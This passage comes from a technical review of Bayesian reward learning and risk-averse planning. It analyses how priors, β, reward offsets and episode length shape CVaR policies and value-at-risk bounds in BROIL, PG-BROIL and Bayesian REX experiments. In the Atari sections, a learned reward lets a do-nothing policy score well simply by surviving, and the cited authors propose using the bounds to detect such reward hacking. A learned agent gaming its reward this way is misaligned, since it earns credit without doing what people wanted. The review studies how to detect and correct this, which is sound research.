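β matters here too, because it affects the known part of the comparison and not the unknown part. Suppose plentiful data from a noisy person establish that β times the saving equals 3. If the designer assumes β = 1, the inferred saving is 3, as above. Assuming β = 2 makes it 1.5 and lowers the threshold for s to about 0.36, while assuming β = 0.5 makes it 6 and raises the threshold to about 1.45. With s = 0.5, the robot crosses if the designer assumes β = 1 and goes around if the designer assumes β = 2. A higher β treats the person as more careful, which makes the known costs look smaller next to an unknown that has not changed.

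### Box, Gaussian and unit-norm priors

The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. A box-shaped prior makes every reward between −Rmax and Rmax equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir propose it for designers with no prior knowledge. For tasks where most states have negligible reward, they propose a Gaussian or Laplacian prior. The Laplacian has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. The table gives the prior standard deviation below which the cautious robot takes the shortcut.

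| Prior on the unknown weight | Tail mass 5% | Tail mass 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Laplacian | 0.64 | 0.43 |

As the tail mass shrinks further, the box threshold settles at 0.87, because the reward cannot fall below −Rmax, while the other two thresholds fall to zero. Heavy tails therefore make the robot more cautious even when the standard deviation is the same, and this effect grows as the tail mass shrinks. The centre of the prior also matters. Ramachandran and Amir's Beta prior, as written, covers only rewards from 0 to Rmax, so an unknown cell could never have a negative reward and the robot would cross at any width.

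Box priors also tie the offset to the differences between states. If the data show that a goal state is better than every other state by 1.5 × Rmax, the others must have rewards no higher than −0.5 × Rmax, because the goal's reward cannot exceed Rmax. Sampled rewards with a larger advantage for the goal therefore tend to have lower rewards elsewhere, so they make up more of the lower tail for policies that seldom reach the goal. This does not happen with a Gaussian prior, because the average reward is independent of the deviations from it.

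Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler runs quickly requires Rmax to shrink as the number of states grows. They say this is no real restriction, because multiplying the posterior mean by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. This is correct, and multiplying all the samples by one constant would not change the policy that CVaR selects either. However, choosing a smaller Rmax before inference while keeping β fixed also weakens the evidence, because all the candidate rewards then predict nearly random behaviour. The posterior therefore stays closer to the prior.

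Unit-norm priors fix the size of the weight vector by requiring the squared weights to sum to one. Bayesian REX and BROIL both use this constraint. Brown and colleagues justify it for BROIL on the grounds that scaling a reward function does not affect its optimal policy. With the norm fixed, β can no longer trade off against the size of the weights, so a higher β makes the posterior more strongly favour weight directions that fit the data.

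Surprisingly, constraining the weights to unit length makes the cautious robot take the shortcut. Suppose the robot has one weight for paved steps and one for unknown ground, and has learned only that paved steps have negative reward. All unit-length pairs with a negative paved weight are equally likely. At a tail mass of 5%, the CVaR is about −5.0 for the long route and about −2.8 for the shortcut, so the robot prefers the shortcut. It took the long route when the paved weight was known to be −1 and the unknown weight had a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1.

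The robot crosses the unknown ground because the norm limits how negative all the weights can be at once. If unknown ground has the worst possible weight, −1, then paved steps have a reward of 0 and crossing has a total reward of only −2. The long route does worst under samples in which each paved step has a reward of almost −1. Brown and colleagues similarly explain one of BROIL's shortcuts across red cells by noting that some samples give white cells a very negative reward and red cells one only slightly lower.

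The constraint can also limit a weight that the demonstrations gave no information about. If the data established that the weight on paved steps is at least 0.9 in size, the weight on unknown ground could be at most 0.44 in size.

### What experiments have measured

A limited search of the earlier papers and work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies the width of the prior or β and measures how the resulting cautious policy changes, though several come close.

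In their work on BROIL, Brown and colleagues used β = 10 in a small grid, where the cautious policy departed from the demonstration in one state. They write that a large β makes the policy match every demonstrated action. In the appendix, they write that they tried a range of β values and "found very similar results". They give no figures for either claim, and it isn't clear whether the second refers to the cautious policy.

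The closest example to the shortcut one is a small grid in which Bajgar and colleagues give the learner tight priors on every reward except that of one tile, whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After one demonstration, a policy that plans with the posterior mean crosses the tile, because crossing has an action value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2. Planning with the mean minus two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes around. They tried only one prior width. Subtracting two prior standard deviations would have lowered the value of crossing by about 16 after discounting, but it fell by only 5.3, so the demonstration had apparently already narrowed the posterior for that tile. The tile's reward is therefore partly constrained by evidence, unlike a weight that only the prior determines.

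Bajgar and colleagues also optimized CVaR at a tail mass of 10% in 100 random grids. They scaled returns so that a random policy's true return is 0 and the optimal policy's is 100. With samples from an accurate but slow sampler, the cautious policy's CVaR was 62.1, against 59.9 for the policy that planned with the mean. The standard errors were 2.3 and 2.8, both larger than the gain. The prior in these grids was the same Gaussian distribution that had generated the true rewards, an advantage that no real designer has. For larger tasks, they chose prior standard deviations to roughly match the size of each task's rewards, starting from 50 for a simulated moon landing and 1 for highway driving, and using 0.5 for Atari games. These values span a factor of 100, so a designer must already know a lot about the units of the reward to choose a suitable prior.

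In a separate test, they generated demonstrations with four values of β and trained their method on each set using each of the same four values. Slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. They measured the probability that the learner gave to the best action, not how a cautious policy behaved, so the result does not show which error is safer for a planner that uses CVaR.

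Other experiments vary the prior but use risk-neutral planning. Ramachandran and Amir compared uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors in simulated adventure games. The Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states, produced inferred rewards closest to the true ones. Vuorio and colleagues used a task in which one door hides a tiger and another hides treasure, and varied the prior mean of the reward for listening before opening a door. The higher this mean, the longer the agent listened and the more often it found the treasure, until at the maximum it listened forever. The agent listened to maximize expected return under uncertainty about the doors, not out of risk aversion, so widening the prior on the listening reward without moving its mean would not change its behaviour.

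## What do value-at-risk bounds on learned rewards show, and what part does episode length play?

Researchers can use a posterior over reward functions to evaluate an existing policy, which is simpler than using it for planning. They compute the policy's return under every sampled reward and take a low percentile, which gives a VaR bound on how badly the policy might do. The effect of each sample's scale and offset depends on whether the bound is on regret or on the return itself.

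### A bound on regret

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) bounds regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the demonstrator's unknown reward. Its example is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients by watching people do it. The staff would first want to know how large the robot's regret might be. If the bound were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations.

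Regret is the difference between two returns under the same sampled reward, so any offset cancels but the scale remains. Brown and Niekum point out that rescaling the reward can therefore give regret any size. To prevent this, they require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one, which fixes the size of the weights but not the spread of the returns.

Their sampler starts from a uniform prior and takes 10,000 steps. Dropping the first 100 and keeping every 20th leaves 495 sampled rewards. For each one, they solve the decision process and subtract the policy's return from the best return to get the regret. They then sort the regrets from smallest to largest. The 95th percentile is roughly the 471st regret. Since 495 samples only estimate that percentile, they use the 478th instead, which gives 95% confidence that the bound is at least as high as the true percentile. This margin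 accounts for sampling error but not for a bad prior or a wrong β.

In 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain, the value-at-risk bound was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time. It was too high by 0.94 on average after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An older theoretical bound was too high by 143 after one demonstration, and reducing that excess to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations.

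Value-at-risk bounds also ranked three driving policies using a single demonstration of safe driving. The bound on regret was 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound that used only the difference in features ranked the safe policy last, because that policy preferred the right lane while the demonstrator changed lanes at random.

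The bound depends on β. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds were reliable for β above 1 and up to 10. At β = 50, the bound was often below the true regret because the model treated mistakes as deliberate choices.

In a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) let the robot stop asking for demonstrations once the bound falls below a threshold. In a small grid, the bound was under 0.0074 after two demonstrations. Such a threshold has meaning only in the units that the weight constraint sets. Brown and Niekum also note that their likelihood tends to favour shaped rewards, and suggest looking for a likelihood that gives nearly equal weight to all rewards with the same optimal policy. They call the best prior for these bounds an open question.

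The main grid experiments used discounting and had no terminal states, so adding a constant to the reward at every step could not affect regret. If a policy can shorten or lengthen an episode, the same constant could change which policy is best, and so change regret.

### How Bayesian REX scores a policy

Computing regret requires the best achievable return under every sampled reward. In an Atari video game, training an agent for just one reward function takes more than ten hours. Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues tested on five Atari games, avoids training an agent for each sampled reward by bounding the return itself.

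1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to turn four consecutive frames into 64 numbers, called features. The training tasks are to reconstruct the image, predict later features, infer the player's action, estimate the time between two moments of a game, and pick the better of two ranked demonstrations.
2. Freeze the network. A reward function is now a list of 64 weights, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum of the features.
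3. Add up the features over each of the 12 demonstrations. Ranking these by game score gives 66 pairs, whose likelihood depends only on the totals.
4. Run a Markov chain over the weights with β = 1, rescaling every proposal to unit length. After 200,000 steps, dropping the first 5,000 and keeping every 20th leaves 9,750 sampled rewards. A laptop can do this in about ten minutes.
5. Play the policy 100 times and average its feature totals. Multiplying the matrix of sampled weights by this one vector gives the policy's return under every sample, and the 5th percentile of those returns is the bound.

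Policies trained on the posterior's mean reward or its most probable reward scored higher than the best demonstration in all five games, so the learned rewards contained useful information about how to play. The offset becomes a problem in the last step, which compares undiscounted returns across samples without subtracting anything, so each sample's zero point affects the percentile.

### Doing nothing for 99,994 steps

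To test the bounds, Brown and colleagues saved an agent at four stages of training on the true game score and called the resulting policies A to D, from least to most trained. They noticed that better policies also played longer games. If the learned reward were slightly positive at every step, a policy could score well just by surviving longer. They therefore added a policy that never presses anything. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, this policy survives until the emulator stops at 99,994 steps.

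| Game and policy | True score | Steps | Mean return | Bound | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, A | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 0.006 |
| Beam Rider, D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 0.011 |
| Beam Rider, do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | −0.016 |
| Seaquest, A | 339 | 1,078 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 0.010 |
| Seaquest, D | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 0.011 |
| Seaquest, do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0.008 |

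In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing has the highest mean return under the learned rewards but by far the lowest value-at-risk bound. Brown and colleagues suggest that such bounds could help detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what people wanted.

Seaquest is a counterexample, because doing nothing there has a bound 33 times as high as policy D's. Adding one demonstration, a 3,000-step recording of doing nothing, with its rank, lowered that bound to −578.2, while those of A to D lay between −0.5 and 2.1. This fix requires someone to have already thought of the bad behaviour and recorded it.

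In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, a policy that does nothing never releases the ball. Its bound was 1.0, slightly above policy A's 0.5 and below those of B, C and D, which ranged from 3.7 to 6.2. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored the most points, 401, about ten times as many as D. But it had the lowest bound, −370.2, so never starting the game looked safer than using this policy. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each of these two policies, ranking the high-scoring game best and the do-nothing game worst. The bounds changed to 289.1 for the high-scoring policy and −13.5 for doing nothing.

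They attribute the −370.2 to unfamiliarity. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the posterior could not rule out that only the lower bricks should be hit. This is plausible, but the policy also played for 8,780 steps, compared with 1,021 for D, and a longer game magnifies any uncertainty about the reward per step. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of episode length.

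An earlier version of the method, in Brown and Niekum's (2019) *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, gave the opposite result in Breakout. It used different features and made the absolute weights sum to one. Doing nothing, this time for 99,994 steps, had a bound of −134.9, well below policy A's −1.7. In Enduro, a racing game, the bounds for A to D were all between −164 and −127 in that version and between 48 and 193 in the later one. So the sign of a bound is weak evidence of whether a policy is acceptable. Brown and Niekum caution that the scale of the true reward is unknown, and that the results are most useful for comparing policies.

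### What a constant reward per step does

Without discounting, adding c to the reward at every step changes a policy's expected return by cL, where L is its average episode length. This shifts all policies' returns equally only if they have the same L. Otherwise, it favors policies with longer episodes when c is positive and shorter episodes when c is negative.

Over 99,994 steps, a tiny c is enough to make the bounds for doing nothing in Beam Rider and Seaquest look completely different. Per step, the bounds are about −0.016 and +0.008. Policy D's mean reward per step is about 0.02 in both games, so the gap between the bounds is about what a competent player earns in one step.

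Adding a constant c to every sampled reward raises each policy's bound by exactly cL. In Beam Rider, adding 0.0164 per step would raise the bound for doing nothing from −1,557 to about 83, above the bounds of all four trained policies. In Seaquest, subtracting 0.0085 per step would lower the bound for doing nothing from 842.5 to about −7, below the bounds of all four.

Sampled rewards can also differ in their constant offset, in which case the gap between a policy's mean return and its bound grows in proportion to episode length. Enduro fits this pattern closely. Brown and colleagues report figures for seven policies, with true scores from 0 to 497 and average lengths from 3,322 to 7,249 steps. For every policy, the gap divided by the average length is between 0.083 and 0.091. The bound is therefore roughly the mean return minus a fixed amount per step, and it depends little on how the policy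 drives.

A risk penalty that depends only on episode length is the same for all games of equal length, so the bound ranks them in the same order as the mean. One of the researchers recorded four styles of driving in Enduro, ranging from good play to ramming other cars, each for 3,325 steps. The bounds ranked them correctly, but so did the means. The gap between mean and bound was between 351 and 363 for all four styles, so the bounds added almost nothing to the comparison.

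The documentation for imitation, a reward-learning library, includes the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". It notes that episodes usually end on success or failure, and that designers must choose the ending conditions carefully for each environment.

### Cutting games to the same length

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of episode length directly in Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens. They recorded eight styles of play and computed bounds for the full games, then for only the first 600 steps. The table shows scores for the full games and leaves out a player who sought out enemy fire and died after 266 steps.

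| Style of play | True score | Full length | Bound, full game | Bound, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good play | 515 | 1,225 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Shoot two columns of aliens only | 315 | 728 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| Fire without dodging | 210 | 638 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| Shoot own shelters | 80 | 712 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Hide behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| Miss on purpose | 0 | 867 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
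| Flee without shooting | 0 | 722 | 19.8 | 11.9 |

In the full games, hiding ranked second and missing on purpose third, although neither scored a point. When the games were equally long, the top three were the three styles that went after aliens.

Dividing the full-game bounds by length would not have worked as well. Hiding would still come second, because the learned reward per step rises during the game. The hiding player's mean return was 32.4 after 600 steps and 83.0 after 938, so its reward per step was about 0.05 over the first 600 steps and 0.15 over the rest. The other players show a similar rise. Pre-training is a likely cause, since one of its tasks is to estimate the time between two moments, and features that track elapsed time help with that. Brown and colleagues observed that many features in Breakout acted as a measure of elapsed time. Subtracting a constant per step would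 not remove such a trend.

Comparing policies over equal lengths of play does not correct other errors in the learned reward. One comparison in Beam Rider used the first 2,000 steps of three policies. A policy that had learned to survive by moving rapidly left and right between the enemies' lines of fire scored 2.2 points and had the lowest bound, 10.2. But the policy trained on the most probable reward had a higher bound than the one trained on the true score (38.1 versus 19.5), even though it scored fewer points (649 versus 2,135). It was optimized for a reward from the same posterior used to compute the bounds, so errors shared by many of the sampled rewards may have raised its bound.

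### The prior on the worst demonstration

Bayesian REX also uses a prior that rejects any reward function under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. Brown and colleagues introduced this prior to help agents train on the learned rewards. They write that it "simply shifts the range of learned returns", because the ranking likelihood is invariant to affine transformations of the reward.

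Rescaling the reward changes this likelihood, and so does adding a constant to the reward at each step when the demonstrations differ in length. The unit-length weights rule out rescaling, but an added constant can still have a large effect. If one demonstration is 1,000 steps longer than another, adding 0.0164 per step, the amount that reversed the Beam Rider ranking, multiplies the odds in its favour by about 13 million. When better demonstrations also last longer, a positive reward per step helps to explain the ranking, so fitting the data shifts the posterior towards rewarding survival.

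The prior discards the reward functions it rejects instead of shifting them up, and it does not change the likelihood ratio between any two it accepts.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of steps survived and points scored, with the vector of two weights scaled to unit length. Every demonstration lasts 100 steps, so the ranking gives no information about the weight on steps. Assume the ranking shows only that the weight on points is positive, and that all weight vectors consistent with this are equally likely. The worst demonstration scored one point.

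| Policy | Steps | Points | Bound without the prior | Bound with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 1,000 | 50 | −980 | 119 |
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 0 | −9,877 | 690 |

The prior discards about half of the reward functions, including nearly all of those that give survival a negative reward. Most of the remaining ones give survival a positive reward, so the bound now favours doing nothing. A similar effect may have contributed to the Seaquest result, but Brown and colleagues report no run without the prior.

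The printed formula doesn't match their description either. It accepts a reward function only if exp(βG) is below zero, where G is the return of the worst demonstration. An exponential is never negative, so the formula would reject every reward function. Removing the exponential would not fix it, since the formula would then accept only reward functions with negative G. The intended condition is presumably G ≥ 0.

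Even that condition is hard to reconcile with the second Breakout run. The added demonstration, in which the player does nothing, ranked last, so its return should have been non-negative under every sampled reward. A policy that never releases the ball plays almost the same game every time, yet its mean return was −5.0. Apparently the prior either still applied to the original worst demonstration or wasn't used.

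### Five networks with a shared baseline

Brown and colleagues also compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five reward networks, trained on the same demonstrations but with different random starting points and excerpts. Before comparing returns, they subtracted each network's average return for policy A from its returns for every policy. This removes any offset that a network adds equally to every policy's returns. The subtraction does not equalize the networks' scales, so a network with large outputs can still dominate the lower tail. With five networks and 100 games per policy, the 5th percentile is around the 25th-lowest of 500 returns, and a single network could supply all of the lowest 25.

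In Beam Rider, policy D had a mean of 282.0 and a bound of −304.0 in the ensemble, while A had a mean of 0 and a bound of −119.5. D plays much better than A, so Brown and colleagues conclude from its lower bound that the ensemble represents risk less accurately than Bayesian REX. The scales may partly explain the result, but the two methods also measure different things. After the subtraction, A's average return is zero under every network, so a bound on average returns would also be zero. A's −119.5 must come from variation between individual games, which Bayesian REX averages out before taking the percentile.

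The ensemble did better than Bayesian REX on the do-nothing policy. It gave that policy a bound below those of A to D in all five games, while Bayesian REX did so in all but Breakout and Seaquest. However, the ensemble gave bounds below −2,000 to the two Beam Rider policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards, which scored over 5,000 points and played for about 10,000 steps.

Subtracting policy A's return doesn't remove the effect of episode length. If a network adds c to the reward at every step, the subtraction in Beam Rider cancels that extra reward for only 1,373 steps, the number A takes. The do-nothing policy keeps it for its other 98,621 steps.

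## How do BROIL and PG-BROIL compute a cautious policy, and where do scale and offset enter?

The Atari bounds evaluate existing policies. Brown and colleagues designed BROIL to search all possible policies for a cautious one, and Javed and colleagues extended it to continuous tasks with PG-BROIL. Both methods use CVaR, which Brown and Niekum had suggested as a possible replacement for VaR in their bounds. Both also compare returns across sampled rewards, so their policies can depend on each sample's scale and offset.

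### From visit counts to a linear program

A linear program maximizes a linear score under linear constraints. A policy's return is not linear in its action probabilities, because early actions affect which states come later. It is linear in the discounted visit counts, so BROIL optimizes those instead. Let u(s, a) be the count for action a in state s. Non-negative numbers u(s, a) are the visit counts of some policy exactly when every state s satisfies

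Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts starts in s plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing u(s, a) by the total count for s gives the probability of taking action a there.

Let V_i be the return under sampled reward i, which is the sum of that reward times u. The CVaR formula contains the shortfall max(0, σ − V_i), which is not linear. BROIL replaces it with a new variable z_i that must be at least 0 and at least σ − V_i. The score subtracts z_i, so the optimizer always makes it as small as these two constraints allow, which is exactly the shortfall. With N equally likely samples and a tail mass of δ, the program maximizes

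λ × average of V_i + (1 − λ) × [σ − (1/δ) × average of z_i]

over u, σ and the z_i. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 1 the planner is risk-neutral, and at λ = 0 it considers only CVaR. The appendix to the BROIL paper prints a plus sign before the z_i term. That must be a misprint, because the score could then grow without limit.

The program has one variable per state-action pair, one per sample, and one more, σ. Solving it for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

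VaR has no such program. Take three equally likely rewards and a tail mass of one third.

| Policy | Returns | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 6, 0, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| P or Q with equal chance | 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 3 |

P has a high VaR because it ignores the first reward, and Q has a high VaR because it ignores the second. A mixture of the two ignores neither and has a lower VaR than both, so a search that improves the policy gradually can get stuck at P or Q even when a better policy exists. With 2,000 samples and a tail mass of 5%, maximizing VaR requires choosing which 100 samples to ignore. Each choice gives an easy linear program, but there are far too many choices to try. The CVaR of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts, so any local maximum of CVaR is also a global maximum.

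*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) links a simpler problem, choosing an action from data already collected, to minimizing VaR. Its algorithm minimizes two upper bounds on the regret instead of VaR.

### Two objectives that differ only in their offsets

BROIL can score a policy by its return or by its baseline difference, which is its return minus the demonstrator's under the same sampled reward. Switching to the baseline difference adds an offset B_i, the negative of the demonstrator's return, to every policy's return under sample i. The average changes by the same amount for all policies, so Brown and colleagues note that this change can be dropped. Only the N constraints then change, from z_i ≥ σ − V_i to z_i ≥ σ − V_i − B_i. BROIL's two objectives are therefore the same program with different offsets. A sample's scale affects more of the program than its offset does,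 because it multiplies V_i in both the average and the constraints.

Their first experiment uses the return itself because there is no demonstrator. A factory machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each step the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement costs have a normal prior. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma prior, with a low mean and a tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 cost functions and computed CVaR over the worst 1%, or 20 samples. The policy never replaces parts at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced average return and greatly improved CVaR. Returns can be compared across samples here because all the sampled cost functions have the same units and the same zero.

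In the second experiment, the rewards have to be learned from one demonstration. The grid has white cells, red cells and a terminal state in the bottom right corner. The demonstration follows white cells to the terminal state. It doesn't show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest path to the terminal state crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior with β = 10 and unit-length weights, and used a tail mass of 5%.

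With full caution (λ = 0), the policy based on returns crosses a red cell, while the one based on baseline differences avoids red cells. As λ rises, the baseline-difference policy shifts toward the shortcut, and at λ = 1 both objectives give the risk-neutral policy, which takes it.

### Why the reference point decides the route

The same posterior can support both answers when the delivery robot chooses between five paved steps and a shortcut of two paved and two unknown steps. The weights again have unit length, and the weight on paving is negative. Suppose the demonstrator took the long route.

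| Route | Average return | CVaR of return | CVaR of baseline difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | −3.2 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | −1.3 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

Comparing returns still favours the shortcut. Subtracting the demonstrator's return gives the long route a score of zero under every sample. The shortcut then scores worst under samples with a weight near −1 on unknown ground and near 0 on paving. Brown and colleagues similarly explain that, in their grid, rewards that would lead into red cells become riskier because the demonstrator visited only white cells.

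BROIL estimates the demonstrator's return from recorded trajectories. If these start somewhere other than where the robot does, their length also affects the policy. For example, if the demonstration is n paved steps somewhere else and the robot can randomize between its two routes, the policy with the best CVaR takes the shortcut with probability 3(5 − n)/13, capped at 1, for n up to 5.

| Paved steps in the demonstration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
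|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shortcut | 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0 |

Zero steps is the same as using the return itself. The posterior is identical in every column, so the robot's caution about unknown ground depends on how long a walk somebody happened to record. (In practice a longer recording would also add evidence, which this example leaves out.)

Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with two older methods, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a worst-case method called LPAL. They plotted each policy's average baseline difference against its CVaR, and BROIL beat both methods on both measures. This is weak evidence, because the program finds the best possible trade-off on those 2,000 samples, so no other method could have done better. The comparison doesn't measure how the policies would do under a person's actual reward.

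Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues asked what happens when the prior or posterior is wrong, and one of them called this "the key issue". Three wanted larger or more complex tests. Reviewers also questioned the linear rewards, the number of variables in large state spaces, and the effect of sampling error on the policy. One thought the cautious policy departed from the demonstration in one state because the actions there had equal value under the planner's objective, but the published version attributes the departure to the assumption that demonstrators sometimes err. No reviewer asked whether returns under different reward samples were comparable, although the grid experiment gives opposite results depending on the offset.

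### The PG-BROIL gradient

BROIL's program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. PG-BROIL drops both requirements by using a policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps based on trial runs. Each update has four stages.

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Add up the rewards on those trajectories under every sampled reward, and average them to estimate each V_i.
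3. Find the σ that maximizes the CVaR formula. The formula is made of straight segments that meet at the V_i, so it is enough to try each V_i in turn. Call the best one σ*.
4. Change the policy's parameters in the direction of the gradient.

The average return contributes λ times the average of the gradients ∇V_i. For the CVaR part, hold σ at σ*. The shortfall max(0, σ* − V_i) then responds to a small change in the policy only if V_i is below σ*, and it falls as V_i rises. Javed and colleagues also count a sample that lies exactly at σ*, which gives

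gradient = Σ p_i × [λ + ((1 − λ)/δ) × 1(V_i ≤ σ*)] × ∇V_i,

where p_i is the sample's probability and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Replacing V_i with a_i V_i + B_i turns ∇V_i into a_i ∇V_i. The offset B_i disappears from the gradient but stays in the condition, where it affects whether the sample counts as a worst case. The scale a_i also affects the condition, and it multiplies the gradient even at λ = 1.

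With 20 samples, a tail mass of 5% and λ = 0.8, the worst sample has a weight of 0.24 and each of the others has 0.04. A large enough negative offset makes any sample the worst one under every policy, which gives it six times the weight of each other sample.

The condition also gives too much weight to samples that are only partly in the tail. The CartPole experiment, in which a cart balances a pole, has seven equally likely rewards and a tail mass of 5%, so CVaR is the lowest return. The gradient of that return should have a weight of 1 − λ, but the formula gives it (1 − λ)/(7 × 0.05), nearly three times as much. A λ of 0.5 therefore acts like one of about 0.26.

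### A cautious cart stops at the zero mark

In that experiment, the reward at each step is b times the cart's position, with b between −1 and 0.2. The average b is −0.4, so the risk-neutral cart goes left, where positions are negative. Javed and colleagues describe staying in the middle of the track as the robust solution. Lower values of λ gave a higher CVaR and a lower average return.

The middle is robust only because position is measured from there. Measuring from the left end would add b times a constant to the reward at every step. If all episodes last equally long, each sampled reward would still rank the policies in the same order as before. But the left end would now have the best worst case, since it is the only place where no value of b gives a negative reward. The cautious cart would then go to the same place as the risk-neutral one. Measuring from the right end would send the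 cautious cart right instead.

In a second task with a hand-written prior, a robot moves towards a known goal past gray areas. Crossing gray is slightly favourable on average, but there is a 5% chance that it is heavily penalised. (The printed reward formula has the wrong sign for this description.) The penalty for distance is the same in every sample and only the reward for gray differs, so the samples share a natural zero. The robot cut through gray at high λ and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. However, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this instability to the focus on so few samples.

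The PG-BROIL experiments also used entropic risk, the smoother measure that Hahami and colleagues later derived for language models, and got similar results. Under entropic risk, an offset B_i multiplies sample i's weight by exp(−κB_i), where κ is the degree of risk aversion, so it acts like a change in the sample's prior probability. The experiments set κ to 0.001 for CartPole and 1 for a task called TrashBot, a thousandfold difference that is consistent with the measure's dependence on the units of reward.

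### TrashBot and the weight on white ground

In the remaining experiments, Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX to infer the posterior from preferences. They compared PG-BROIL with several other methods, including training a policy on the posterior's mean reward. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

| Task and measure | Mean-reward policy | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot, trash collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
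| TrashBot, steps in gray region | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Reacher, steps in uncertain region | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Reacher, steps at target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The TrashBot results cover ten random seeds at λ = 0.8, which Javed and colleagues chose because it performed best. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ that way. In an appendix, PG-BROIL collects 9.2 pieces of trash and spends 2.0 steps in gray after the same amount of training, so the near-perfect avoidance of gray may not be typical.

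TrashBot's reward has three weights, for being in the gray region, being in the white region and picking up trash. The robot learns them from three preferences between pairs of trajectories that a person steered. Javed and colleagues describe gray as the boundary and white as the area where trash appears. They don't say that the two regions cover every position, but their description suggests it.

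If they do, exactly one of the two features is on at each step, and adding a constant to both weights adds a per-step offset. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length give no information about it, so only the prior and the normalization of the weights limit it. Test episodes last 100 steps, so a policy that spends G steps in gray and collects T pieces of trash has a return of

100 × w_white + (w_gray − w_white) × G + w_trash × T.

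The first term is the same for every policy, so it is purely an offset. It is also large compared with the reward for collecting trash. A difference of 0.1 in the white weight changes the return by 10, while collecting 8.4 pieces of trash adds at most 8.4 because no weight can exceed 1. For any policy that mostly stays out of gray, the worst case is therefore usually the sample with the lowest white weight.

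With 20 samples and a tail mass of 5%, that one sample has six times the weight of any other. It probably also rewards trash more than most samples do. In the samples from one seed, Javed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between the weights on white and trash. They say PG-BROIL succeeds because negative white weights stop it from collecting reward just by staying in the white region. Their explanation fits this account, but it means an offset steered the policy towards trash.

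It is also doubtful that TrashBot needed caution. Javed and colleagues report that the mean reward penalizes gray and gives white and trash roughly equal weights. In an episode of fixed length, the best policy for that reward also collects trash and stays out of gray. The mean-reward policy would then have collected only 1.6 pieces of trash because training got stuck, not because the objective was bad. Javed and colleagues give a similar reason for why a different method, which trained on the single most likely reward, failed. Using the baseline difference would cancel the white offset if the demonstrations also lasted 100 steps. They derive the gradient for the baseline difference, but their experiments use the return itself.

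### Reacher and Boxing

Reacher is a better test of caution than TrashBot. In this robot arm task, the reward is learned from five preferences, none of which involves the uncertain region. In the test, that region sometimes lies between the arm and its target. The reward has one weight for being at the target and one for being in the uncertain region, and is zero everywhere else. Neither weight can act as a constant per step, so Reacher doesn't have TrashBot's offset problem.

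The posterior mean gives the uncertain region a positive weight, so the mean-reward policy often enters it. PG-BROIL mostly stays out without spending less time at the target. But these results come from only three seeds, at λ = 0.15, with large standard deviations. Javed and colleagues don't explain how they chose this λ.

Scale still matters in Reacher because each sample's weight vector has unit length. A sample with a weight near −1 or 1 on the uncertain region must have a weight near 0 on the target. An arm that reaches the target and stays out of the region therefore gets its lowest returns from the samples that weight the region most heavily, whether the weight is positive or negative.

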